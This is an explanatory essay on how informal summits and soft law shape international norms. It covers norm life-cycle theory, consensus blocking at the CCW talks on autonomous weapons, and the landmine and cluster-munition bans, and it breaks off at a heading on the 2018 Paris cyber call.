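# Informal multi-stakeholder summits and the making of international norms on emerging technologies

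## What norms are and where states make them

An informal summit is a high-level meeting that a host government calls outside any treaty body. Leaders, ministers or senior officials attend by invitation, and company executives, scientists and campaigners often take part in the meeting or in events around it. The summits produce declarations and voluntary pledges, which are not legally binding. Governments used them between 2010 and 2016 to tighten the protection of nuclear material, and since 2023 have used them for military AI and for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Supporters say the summits let governments keep making progress when treaty talks stall, while critics say they let governments appear active. Much of the dispute is about whether such meetings create norms.

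### Norms, treaties, standards and policies

A norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law. Political scientists use a similar definition. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because norms concern what is appropriate, breaking one brings disapproval, while keeping it brings praise or, once everybody takes the norm for granted, no reaction. Norms are not always good. Slavery, for example, rested on widely shared beliefs about what was proper.

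Landmines show how a norm differs from a treaty rule. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its parties from ever using anti-personnel mines. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Under the Convention, parties must perform a treaty in good faith, and the treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. The United States did not join the Mine Ban Treaty, so the ban does not bind it. Yet American officials in the 1990s kept explaining why they still needed mines in South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink read those explanations as a sign that the United States recognised a norm, since without one its officials would have had nothing to explain.

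A technical standard specifies how to build or connect things. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body of engineers, publishes the protocols computers use to exchange data. A firm that ignores them does nothing wrong, but its product won't connect. A company policy binds only the company that adopts it, and that company can change it alone. Google, for example, published principles in 2018 that ruled out AI for weapons, and removed that passage in February 2025.

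These categories overlap, and one can turn into another. In *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, Sweijs and Romansky (2024) count the standards and protocols of non-state bodies as a smaller kind of norm, alongside the norms that governments promote for other governments. They also note that a social norm becomes a legal one when states codify it. A company policy can become a norm too, if competitors copy it and the public blames any firm that doesn't.

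Most of what informal summits produce is soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding but are intended to guide conduct. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, is currently trying to define the kind made between states. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional definition from the Commission's drafting committee: a written agreement between states, international organisations or both, which "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. A document's title does not settle whether it is binding, since a "memorandum of understanding" may turn out to be a treaty. Even a clause disclaiming legal force is only "normally sufficient" evidence that the participants meant it. The committee left out private entities, so its definition does not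 cover a pledge by an AI company, although diplomats would readily call that soft law.

### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink proposed that norms pass through a life cycle of three stages: emergence, cascade and internalisation. Different people drive each stage for different reasons, and an observer should look for different evidence at each one.

Norms begin to emerge through the work of norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about how others ought to behave. Henry Dunant of Geneva saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, helped to found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and promoted the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to treat captured medical staff as neutral rather than as spoils of war. Much of an entrepreneur's work is describing a familiar practice in new terms so that people come to see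 it as wrong. Entrepreneurs also need a platform, such as a campaign network or an international organisation, and eventually they need governments to take up the cause.

The evidence at this point is mostly verbal, such as a new phrase in a declaration that a few governments defend. This proves little on its own, because a state may profess a norm to improve its reputation or to get into a discussion, and change nothing at home. Sweijs and Romansky call this "norm signalling".

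Some emerging norms reach a tipping point, after which acceptance speeds up. Finnemore and Sikkink observed that this rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach that point, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, by which time twenty states had granted women the vote. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. About sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and governments signed the treaty that December.

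Which states sign up also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, or if it has unusual moral standing. France and Britain produced landmines, so their decision to support the ban in mid-1997 mattered more than the support of a country that had never made or laid any. South Africa under Nelson Mandela carried weight because of its moral standing.

Finnemore and Sikkink offered the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and conceded that nobody had a theory of why tipping happens or a way to predict it. A third of today's 193 UN members is about 64, and a summit declaration can collect roughly that many signatures without the countries that matter most to its subject. However, Petrova studied the bans on landmines and cluster munitions and argued that those cascades took off partly because great powers opposed the bans, and that campaigners and a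 group of leading states deliberately drove the cascades.

In a cascade, states start to adopt the norm without much pressure from their own citizens. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote unless domestic suffrage organisations pushed hard for it; afterwards, countries with no such movement did so. Governments that already accept the norm praise those that join and criticise those that do not, while campaigners and international organisations monitor and publicise what states do. Leaders give way because they want legitimacy at home and abroad, want to belong, and care what others think of them. Signs of a cascade are criticism of violators and repeated citation of the norm, especially by governments that had no hand in the original text. A violator's denial or plea of special circumstances is also evidence, because it implies that the government accepts that breaking the norm needs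 to be justified.

In the last stage, internalisation, people no longer argue about the norm. Few governments today debate whether medics deserve protection in war, for example. Professional training and habit keep the norm going. A fully internalised norm is hard to observe because the evidence for it is changed behaviour and an absence of debate.

Changed behaviour is also tricky evidence. Finnemore and Sikkink kept the existence of a norm separate from the conduct it is supposed to explain, since otherwise the claim that norms change conduct would be circular. A state may do what a norm requires because it was going to do so anyway. The evidence is more convincing when the change came after the commitment and required the state to give something up.

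Later scholars have mostly disputed the last stage of the life cycle. *Norm internalisation revisited* (García Iommi, 2019) argues that norms remain open to contest even at the end of a cascade. *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva, drew attention to Ryder McKeown's idea of "norm regress", in which the life cycle runs backwards, and used American revisionism about torture as the example. *Why norms rarely die* disputes the more pessimistic versions of this idea. It argues that compliance rises and falls and interpretations shift, but norms seldom vanish, partly because each is connected to many others.

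Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that a norm usually stays robust when challengers dispute how it applies to a case, provided that the dispute does not become permanent. It tends to weaken when they dispute whether it is valid at all. In their contemporary cases, disputes shifted towards validity because international institutions were perceived as procedurally unfair. If that holds generally, the choice of venue affects a norm's prospects long after the meeting ends.

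### Venues, from formal to informal

States have been moving towards the informal end of the range. From the 1950s to the 1990s they deposited between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties with the UN Secretary-General in each decade; in the 2000s they deposited 20. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters compiled these figures in *When Structures Become Shackles* (2014) and distinguished three ways lawmaking can be informal. The process may run outside the traditional international organisations, the actors may be regulators, agencies or others who are not diplomats, and the output may be something other than a treaty. The three need not go together. A leaders' summit has traditional actors and an informal output, while the Mine Ban Treaty came out of an improvised process and is as binding as any other treaty.

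The treaty conference is the most formal setting, where states negotiate a text under agreed rules of procedure. Invitations usually go to all states, and other organisations may observe. Under the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts its text by a two-thirds vote of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A single state therefore cannot block the text unless the conference has chosen to decide by consensus. The treaty binds only the states that later accept it, normally by ratification.

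UN bodies have fixed membership and standing procedures, and states' power to block decisions varies considerably among them. All 193 members sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are generally recommendations. Consensus there means adopting a text without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that a single member can break consensus by asking for a vote, but the majority may still pass the resolution. According to the same page, members seek unanimity because states that did not vote for a non-binding text are less likely to carry it out.

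A consensus rule is stricter because a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum that discusses autonomous weapons, works this way, so any party can block an agreement. In the Security Council, only the five permanent members have a veto. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind every UN member.

The G7 and the G20 are informal intergovernmental organizations. Their members meet regularly and share an understanding of why, but neither group has a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal 2011) proposed roughly this definition, and Vabulas and Snidal (2020) also counted the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting weapons shipments, as one of these organizations. Despite the informality,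 each leader's sherpa, a senior official who prepares the summit and follows up on the leader's promises, observes strict routines. Only members make decisions, and any of them can hold out over the wording of the communiqué, the joint statement that all governments at a summit agree on. Agreeing to it creates no legal duty. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker 2024) describes this as deciding together without handing authority to anyone.

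Non-members can sometimes join in a club's work. The G7's 2023 guidelines for developers of advanced AI, for example, now have a Friends Group of 54 states and the European Union.

In their 2011 draft, Vabulas and Snidal suggested that informal bodies suit states that are unsure what other states want, or that need speed, flexibility or deliberate vagueness. An informal body may grow into a formal one, but need not. They also raised the possibility that some governments use an informal body to prevent the creation of a stronger one.

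An invited summit has no standing membership. The host draws up the guest list, usually writes the first draft of the communiqué and decides how to handle dissent. Guests have no formal veto, but each gains leverage over the wording if the host wants everyone to sign. Otherwise, a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025. The resulting text is soft law, which commits its signatories politically.

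Gatherings that companies, engineers or campaigners run themselves are the furthest from the treaty conference. The organisers decide who comes, governments may attend as guests or not at all, and no state can block the outcome. The outcome binds only those who adopt it, but they can be a great many people, as with the internet's protocols.

### Being in the room and having a say

A multi-stakeholder process includes companies, researchers or civil society as well as governments, however much influence they have. Participants range from a campaigner who gives a talk in a side hall, with no share in the decision, to an employers' delegate at the International Labour Organization, who has a vote. Each country sends the ILO two government delegates, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately.

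Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI forums up to mid-2025 and found that in nearly all of them governments set the agenda, consulted others early on, negotiated among themselves and then signed. More than 2,000 people attended the 2023 summit in The Hague on military AI, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before it opened, according to a diplomat Natorski interviewed. At the OECD, a group that included industry, trade unions and academics drafted input for the organisation's AI principles, which intergovernmental committees then reworked and adopted. When the Council of Europe negotiated its AI convention, states excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States.

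Many governments want states to lead. In talks on a UN digital compact in 2023, the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, insisted on a state-led process with full and equal participation of all states. A serious argument for this is that a small country has one vote in the General Assembly, while nothing guarantees it a comparable voice in a meeting full of technology companies.

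Natorski's evidence concerns who negotiates and signs. Private conversations with the host's drafting team can also influence a text, but the list of signatories doesn't show them. Companies do decide on the pledges they make in their own name. At Seoul in 2024, for example, a group of technology firms adopted a business pledge separate from the two government declarations.

### Summits and calls, 1996 to 2026

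The meetings below concern weapons, nuclear material, cyberspace and AI. REAIM stands for Responsible AI in the Military Domain.

| Series or call | Meeting | Date | Host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ottawa Process (landmines) | Several conferences | October 1996 to December 1997 | Canada; Norway for the negotiating conference |
| Oslo Process (cluster munitions) | Several conferences | February 2007 to December 2008 | Norway; Ireland for the negotiating conference |
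| Nuclear Security Summits | Washington | April 2010 | United States |
| | Seoul | March 2012 | South Korea |
| | The Hague | March 2014 | Netherlands |
| | Washington | March to April 2016 | United States |
| Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace (2018 Paris cyber call) | Paris | November 2018 | France |
| REAIM summits | The Hague | February 2023 | Netherlands |
| | Seoul | September 2024 | South Korea |
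| | A Coruña | February 2026 | Spain |
| AI summit series | Bletchley Park | November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| | Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom |
| | Paris | February 2025 | France and India |
| | New Delhi | February 2026 | India |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (2026 Paris AI call) | Paris | November 2026 | France |

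## Why consensus negotiations stall and what changes outside them

### How one state sets the level

When a single objection can stop a decision, most blocking happens well before the final session, while delegates are still editing the text.

Suppose a group of governments is negotiating how strictly to guard some dangerous material. Each has a ceiling, the strictest rule it would accept rather than have no agreement. The chair circulates a draft. Any government whose ceiling is below the draft objects, so the chair weakens the text and tries again. The objections stop once the draft has come down to the lowest ceiling in the room. Governments that wanted a stricter rule could now object themselves, but they accept the weak text as long as they think it is better than no agreement, so the least willing government sets the level for everyone without persuading anyone.

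A reluctant state can hold out for long only if it is content to leave without a deal. Others can sometimes persuade it to accept more by giving it something it wants in another part of the negotiation, or by criticising it in public if it cares about its reputation. The hardest state to move is one that likes things as they are, because delay gives it what it wants. It can stall without openly opposing the goal by querying the agenda, asking for softer verbs or saying that its capital has not sent instructions.

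States still have good reasons to keep the consensus rule. Outvoting a major military power on a weapons treaty does not bind that power to the treaty. Consensus keeps such states in the talks and makes them more likely to carry out what they agree to. It also protects small countries, because an objection from Panama counts as much as one from the United States. Leaving a consensus forum therefore lets other states act without waiting for the reluctant ones, but it does not get the reluctant ones to join.

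### Five states and their safeguards

The value of that freedom depends on who the other states are. Suppose the strictest safeguards that five states would accept are rated 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Under consensus, all five adopt safeguards rated 2. If each state instead separately pledges the strictest safeguards it would accept, and keeps its pledge, the average rating is 6.

An average treats the five states as equally important, which they rarely are. Suppose the state at 2 holds 80% of the dangerous material and the other four hold 5% each. Weighting each pledge by the material it covers gives 0.80 × 2 + 0.05 × (4 + 6 + 8 + 10) = 3.0, so the gain over consensus falls from four points to one. Moving the large holder alone from 2 to 3.25, with everyone else staying at 2, would give the same result. If the most willing state holds the 80% instead, the weighted result is 9.0.

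| Arrangement | Levels adopted | Simple average | Weighted, if the least willing state holds 80% | Weighted, if the most willing state holds 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus text | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Separate pledges | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Pledges that depend on the least willing state | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the other four states act only when the laggard does, and the gain disappears. Whether states behave like this depends on the subject. A country that guards its own nuclear material better is safer even if its neighbours do nothing, but one that gives up a weapon its rival keeps may be less safe, so it has a reason to wait. Even the weighted average can overstate the gain, because if thieves look for the worst-guarded site, the lowest level of security matters most and pledges from the other four states do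 little.

The example also assumes that states do no more than a consensus text calls for. Governments are free to do more, and some do. But stricter safeguards cost money, and officials may find it easier to get a budget for an international commitment than for a measure their country takes alone. A summit can help by setting a date on which leaders have to announce something in front of their peers. It can also let willing states pledge together, as they did through the "gift baskets" of the Nuclear Security Summits.

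### Autonomous weapons at the CCW

The talks on autonomous weapons show how a consensus rule works. These weapons identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties and five protocols, each restricting a type of weapon. The parties adopted the most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

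According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles.

In November 2023 the parties told the group to agree by consensus on the "elements of an instrument", and left open what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). Delegates could therefore spend three years drafting parts of a text without deciding whether it would be a treaty. The group had ten days a year and was to report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, objected in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that the parties had committed themselves to three years of low ambition. In October 2023 the Secretary-General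 and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called for a legally binding instrument by 2026. In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, conceded that states would realistically miss that date, ThePrint reported.

The group worked by editing a "rolling text", and any delegation could ask for deletions. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reported that Belgium warned of a "consensus spree" in which delegates would keep deleting paragraphs. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. In den Bosch later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the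 agreed text defined lethal autonomous weapons systems. The agreement was real progress twelve years after the first expert meeting, but it didn't commit anyone to negotiate.

Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution over objections. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A second resolution passed in December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York that were open to countries outside the CCW. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but by 2025 it was voting against such resolutions.

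On 29 October 2026, the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, passed the resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted no. The resolution called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". That wording left the legal form open, which may partly explain the broad support. Stop Killer Robots counted fewer states, 98, that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The resolution also sent the matter back to Geneva, where either the United States or Russia could block it alone.

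The Review Conference met there from 16 to 20 November 2026, ending in the early hours of the 21st. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. Løvold (2026) followed the changes from there in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, but the successive drafts support his account of how the text shrank.

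| Stage | What the draft mandate proposed |
| --- | --- |
| 23 October | Negotiate, with a draft protocol complete by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
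| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Treaty supporters made most of these concessions themselves, hoping to bring Russia and the United States on board. They still saw each new draft as better than nothing, so they had a reason to accept it. The two opponents held different positions. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said in the corridors that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations.

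The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. A Swiss ambassador presided over the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry praised "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduced that praise alongside a news summary with a much cooler verdict. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate binding rules.

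The 2026 mandate goes a little further than the 2023 one, since the group may now draft a whole instrument rather than elements of one. But it still leaves the legal form undecided, and any party can block a decision on it. The mandate also contains no rule about weapons, whereas even the weakest outcome in the five-state example included some safeguards.

Løvold concluded that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside consensus negotiations. Governments did this for landmines and cluster munitions, and could do it again. But a treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States and Russia would not cover several of the most important militaries.

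### The case for informal agreements, and the objections

States that leave a stalled negotiation do not have to write a treaty elsewhere. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, found that the number of informal intergovernmental organisations had risen from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while the number of formal ones had grown only from 320 to 340. The best-known explanation, given by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal in 2000, is that states choose softer agreements when harder ones are too difficult to reach, for instance because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain or the subject is politically charged. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise their account in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010), agreements vary in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how far they let a third party, such as a court, interpret and enforce them,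 and an agreement that is weak in any of these respects is "soft". Even a binding treaty can be soft if its wording is so vague that each party may do as it likes.

One advantage of informal agreements is speed, because governments argue less over a text that no court will apply and can avoid slow approval procedures at home. An American president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate for a treaty but can agree to a communiqué without any vote. The objection is that skipping these procedures also deprives parliaments and voters of their say. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers argued that soft law can act as a smokescreen for administrative power, to the detriment of citizens. This objection is hard to meet by improving the text, because the speed comes from skipping the vote. A later government can also drop the pledge just as easily.

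Informal agreements also make it easier for governments to commit. Governments bargain hard and at length over binding promises because breaking one can have serious consequences. Defenders of soft law argue that without that threat, governments may promise more than they would in a treaty. Critics reply that a promise nobody can enforce is also easy to ignore. Abbott and Snidal themselves saw the appeal of hard law where cooperation would bring large benefits and the temptation to cheat is strong. Limits on weapons often fit that description, because a state that secretly breaks them may gain an advantage over those that comply.

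What states promise also matters. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguished compliance, where conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule changes conduct. A pledge to continue existing practice achieves only compliance, as does a treaty that requires nothing more. In the five-state example, the summit's average of 6 is therefore a gain only if the states would otherwise have done less.

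Flexibility is useful when states do not yet know which rules will work. Vabulas and Snidal argued that an informal body can then complement formal ones by giving states a low-risk place to agree on a common solution, which formal bodies or national authorities carry out. Their example is the Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors agree on standards. The committee has no legal power over any country, so it relies on national authorities to put the standards into their own rules. Vabulas and Snidal added that states sometimes use an informal body in place of a formal one because they want weaker enforcement. Those states may gain flexibility without solving the problem.

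Vabulas and Snidal acknowledged that a body with few permanent staff may struggle with complex problems that need administration. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argued that if the preferences and power of states have driven the growth of informal bodies, many of these bodies may be poorly suited to the problems they face. The growth in their number is therefore not evidence that informality works. The theory concerns clubs whose members meet regularly, whereas a one-off summit has even fewer ways to check what happened afterwards.

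Organisers can also choose the participants, which is partly why Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters defended informal lawmaking. A treaty may rest on what they called "thin" consent, given by a diplomat on behalf of a state. An informal process can bring in regulators, companies and other affected groups and seek a "thick" consensus among them. They thought thick consensus could be more legitimate than thin consent, but only if the process met demanding standards, and they warned that informal structures can also become restrictive.

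Because the host chooses who attends an informal summit, it can leave out a government that would obstruct the talks, but also one that would raise an inconvenient point. The excluded government has no procedure for appeal. A small state that could block a text that would harm it in Geneva can only refuse to sign at an invited summit. Companies and campaigners depend on the host in the same way, unless the organisers publish rules on who may attend and how they will use participants' comments.

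The last objection is forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits their position. Most earlier literature treated soft law as an alternative to binding law or a step towards it. Shaffer and Pollack argued that states also use each to undermine the other, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified foods. They expected the two kinds of law to support each other when powerful states agree and to conflict when those states disagree, especially over who bears the costs. Soft forums may then lose their advantages, because governments bargain over a voluntary text as hard as they would over a treaty once it has consequences in a binding system elsewhere.

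In the debate over autonomous weapons, the United States presented voluntary norms at the Review Conference as its preferred alternative to treaty prohibitions, while many other states wanted binding rules. Both sides could sign the same declaration at an informal summit, such as one of the REAIM meetings on military AI. Supporters of a treaty could treat the declaration as a first draft of one, and opponents could cite it as a reason no treaty is needed. A government's signature would not show which view it took, but its conduct in the next round of formal talks might.

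## What campaigners, experts and companies bring

Governments that leave a stalled negotiation still have to write a rule, persuade other governments to accept it and check who follows it. People outside government can help with these tasks in four main ways.

Campaigners, experts and companies can supply evidence and expertise. A surgeon who treats mine victims or an engineer who has traced a cyberattack may know things that officials don't, and a lawyer can turn that knowledge into a workable rule. Governments can still ignore the advice. Campaigners can also apply public pressure, which makes it politically harder for governments to refuse. This pressure works best on ministers who care about their reputation and would lose little by agreeing.

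Companies often control the technology. Governments usually need a software firm's cooperation to fix a flaw in its product, which the firm can fix on its own. But the firm will have to follow the norm, so it may prefer a weak one.

Outsiders can also monitor promises, which is most useful when governments have not assigned anyone to do it or are unwilling to accuse their allies. They can embarrass a government that breaks a promise, but they cannot punish it.

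### How the landmine ban came about

Six non-governmental organisations began campaigning for a worldwide ban on landmines in 1992, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty*. Their coalition, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, criticised governments openly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also supported a ban but avoided singling out governments in public. It worked with a network of professional military officers, and its special status gave it access to officials whom campaigners often could not reach. Maslen and Herby, who were both members of the ICRC's delegation at the final negotiations, saw the two approaches as complementary in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998).

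States first tried to deal with mines in the CCW. Its review conference ended on 3 May 1996 with tighter rules but no ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Canada then invited pro-ban governments to Ottawa in October. Fifty, including the United States, took full part, and 24 more observed. In the closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. The challenge surprised the delegates. The ICRC's president, the UN Secretary-General and the ICBL backed it at once, but many government representatives criticised it. *The Ottawa Process*, a set of lessons for NGOs, notes that they had agreed only to a milder declaration.

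Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks, and governments discussed successive versions in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997. Some meetings dealt with the text, but Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled that many others served to convince governments that only a comprehensive ban would solve the problem. The ICBL brought landmine survivors into the negotiations, according to Mines Action Canada's *Canada made history*. Survivors could describe what mines do, and their presence put pressure on delegates who wanted to keep the weapon.

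In Brussels, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. The declaration was not legally binding, but only states that had endorsed it could vote at the negotiating conference in Oslo that September. Other states could attend as observers, as could the ICRC and the ICBL. If consensus proved impossible, a two-thirds majority could decide, so no single state could block the result.

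These rules worked against the United States in Oslo, where its negotiators wanted exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines built into mixed weapons systems. Delegates debated the Korean exception at length, then rejected both requests. In the CCW, the United States could have held up the whole treaty over either point, but in Oslo it had no veto and stayed out of the treaty.

The ICRC and the ICBL had no vote, but several of their proposals ended up in the treaty. Maslen and Herby recorded what happened to the proposals.

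| Who asked | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICRC and ICBL | Remove "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine, so that no state could exempt a mine by claiming it had another main purpose | Accepted |
| ICRC | Ten years to clear mined land, with extensions for states that need them | Accepted |
| ICRC | Help with victims' care and rehabilitation from states able to provide it | Accepted |
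| ICBL | Help with survivors' return to social and economic life | Accepted |
| ICRC | An independent mechanism to investigate credible reports of mine use | Partly accepted, as fact-finding missions |
| ICRC | Entry into force with fewer than 40 ratifications | Rejected |
| ICBL | Explicit rules for all sides in a conflict, including insurgents | Rejected |

The table probably overstates the two organisations' influence a little. Germany and more than 20 other delegations already thought "primarily" needed clarifying when they adopted the CCW's amended rules, so governments were not united against the ICRC and the ICBL. But governments at the Vienna meeting were about evenly divided over the definition, and more of them came to support the change in the following months, while both organisations pressed for it.

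The conference finished early. Maslen and Herby gave much of the credit to its South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and also mentioned the media attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech, 122 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. The ICBL received that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

### Monitoring the ban, and losing members

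Negotiators disagreed about how to verify compliance. Some wanted the detailed verification typical of arms control treaties. The ICRC favoured as much verification as possible but urged states not to delay the ban over the question, because states had largely respected earlier bans that had no verification. The final treaty relies on reports from its members and allows fact-finding missions.

Campaigners took on much of the remaining work. The ICBL publishes *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report on mine use and casualties. The 2026 edition counted 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and unexploded ordnance in 2025, a five-year high, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). It also found new mine use by the armed forces of Ukraine, a treaty member, and of Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which are not members. Many treaty members are reluctant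 to accuse Ukraine because they support it against Russia, but a campaign group can do so more easily.

The ban seems to have influenced at least one state that never joined. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, produced no new ones and transferred none until it offered some to Ukraine in 2024. American forces may have had little need for mines in those years. Still, successive governments accepted restrictions on a weapon they had a legal right to use, as one would expect if the norm had influenced them.

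That restraint has since weakened. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that removes geographic limits on where American forces may use mines.

Five European members had meanwhile decided to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, with Poland's the last, on 20 February 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five governments cited the threat from Russia, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to start producing mines. Lithuania told the treaty's annual meeting that withdrawal was a "sovereign decision" (Republic of Lithuania, 2025).

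Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) lists at least 22 treaty members, the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and the ICBL among the critics of the withdrawals. Tun Channereth, a Cambodian landmine survivor who accepted the 1997 Nobel Prize for the ICBL, delivered an appeal from 101 Nobel laureates. None of the five governments changed its mind, which is fairly strong evidence that public pressure has limits. Most governments that signed in 1997 gave up a weapon they did not expect to need, whereas in 2025 campaigners were asking governments to go without one they thought might help against an invasion.

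An analysis published on ReliefWeb suggested that these governments withdrew mainly to show that they would do everything they could to resist an attack, and less to gain a new defence. If so, the strength of the norm may have encouraged them to break it, since defying a widely respected taboo is a good way to signal resolve.

The treaty's legal form did make some difference. Negotiators in 1997 argued over whether to allow withdrawal at all, and settled on requiring six months' notice and barring a state at war from leaving until the war ends. The five withdrawing states therefore had to give notice and wait. Ukraine could not leave, so in July 2025 it declared the treaty "suspended". The other members replied in December that the treaty permits no suspension. They also expressed "regret" over the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered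 that wording too weak.

The treaty still binds 162 states, and the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined while the five were leaving. But the five departures are more serious than a dispute over interpretation, because those countries had kept the ban for years and then concluded that it was wrong for their situation.

### Cluster munitions, by the same route

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later, much as landmines do. In November 2006 the members of the CCW again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February, and a coalition of NGOs campaigned alongside them. Governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. MAG, a mine-clearing organisation, says the mine ban inspired this effort.

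The Oslo process repeated the main features of the Ottawa process, including a deadline, a core of committed governments and rules that denied opponents a veto. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. Lithuania left the resulting treaty in March 2025, several months before it gave notice that it would leave the landmine treaty.

Both processes began informally, but campaigners and the leading governments sought binding law from early on and got it. The two cases therefore support the claim that states can start work outside a blocked forum, but they don't show that a voluntary declaration alone would have changed conduct. A process that ended in a declaration is a better test of that.

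### The 2018 Paris cyber call

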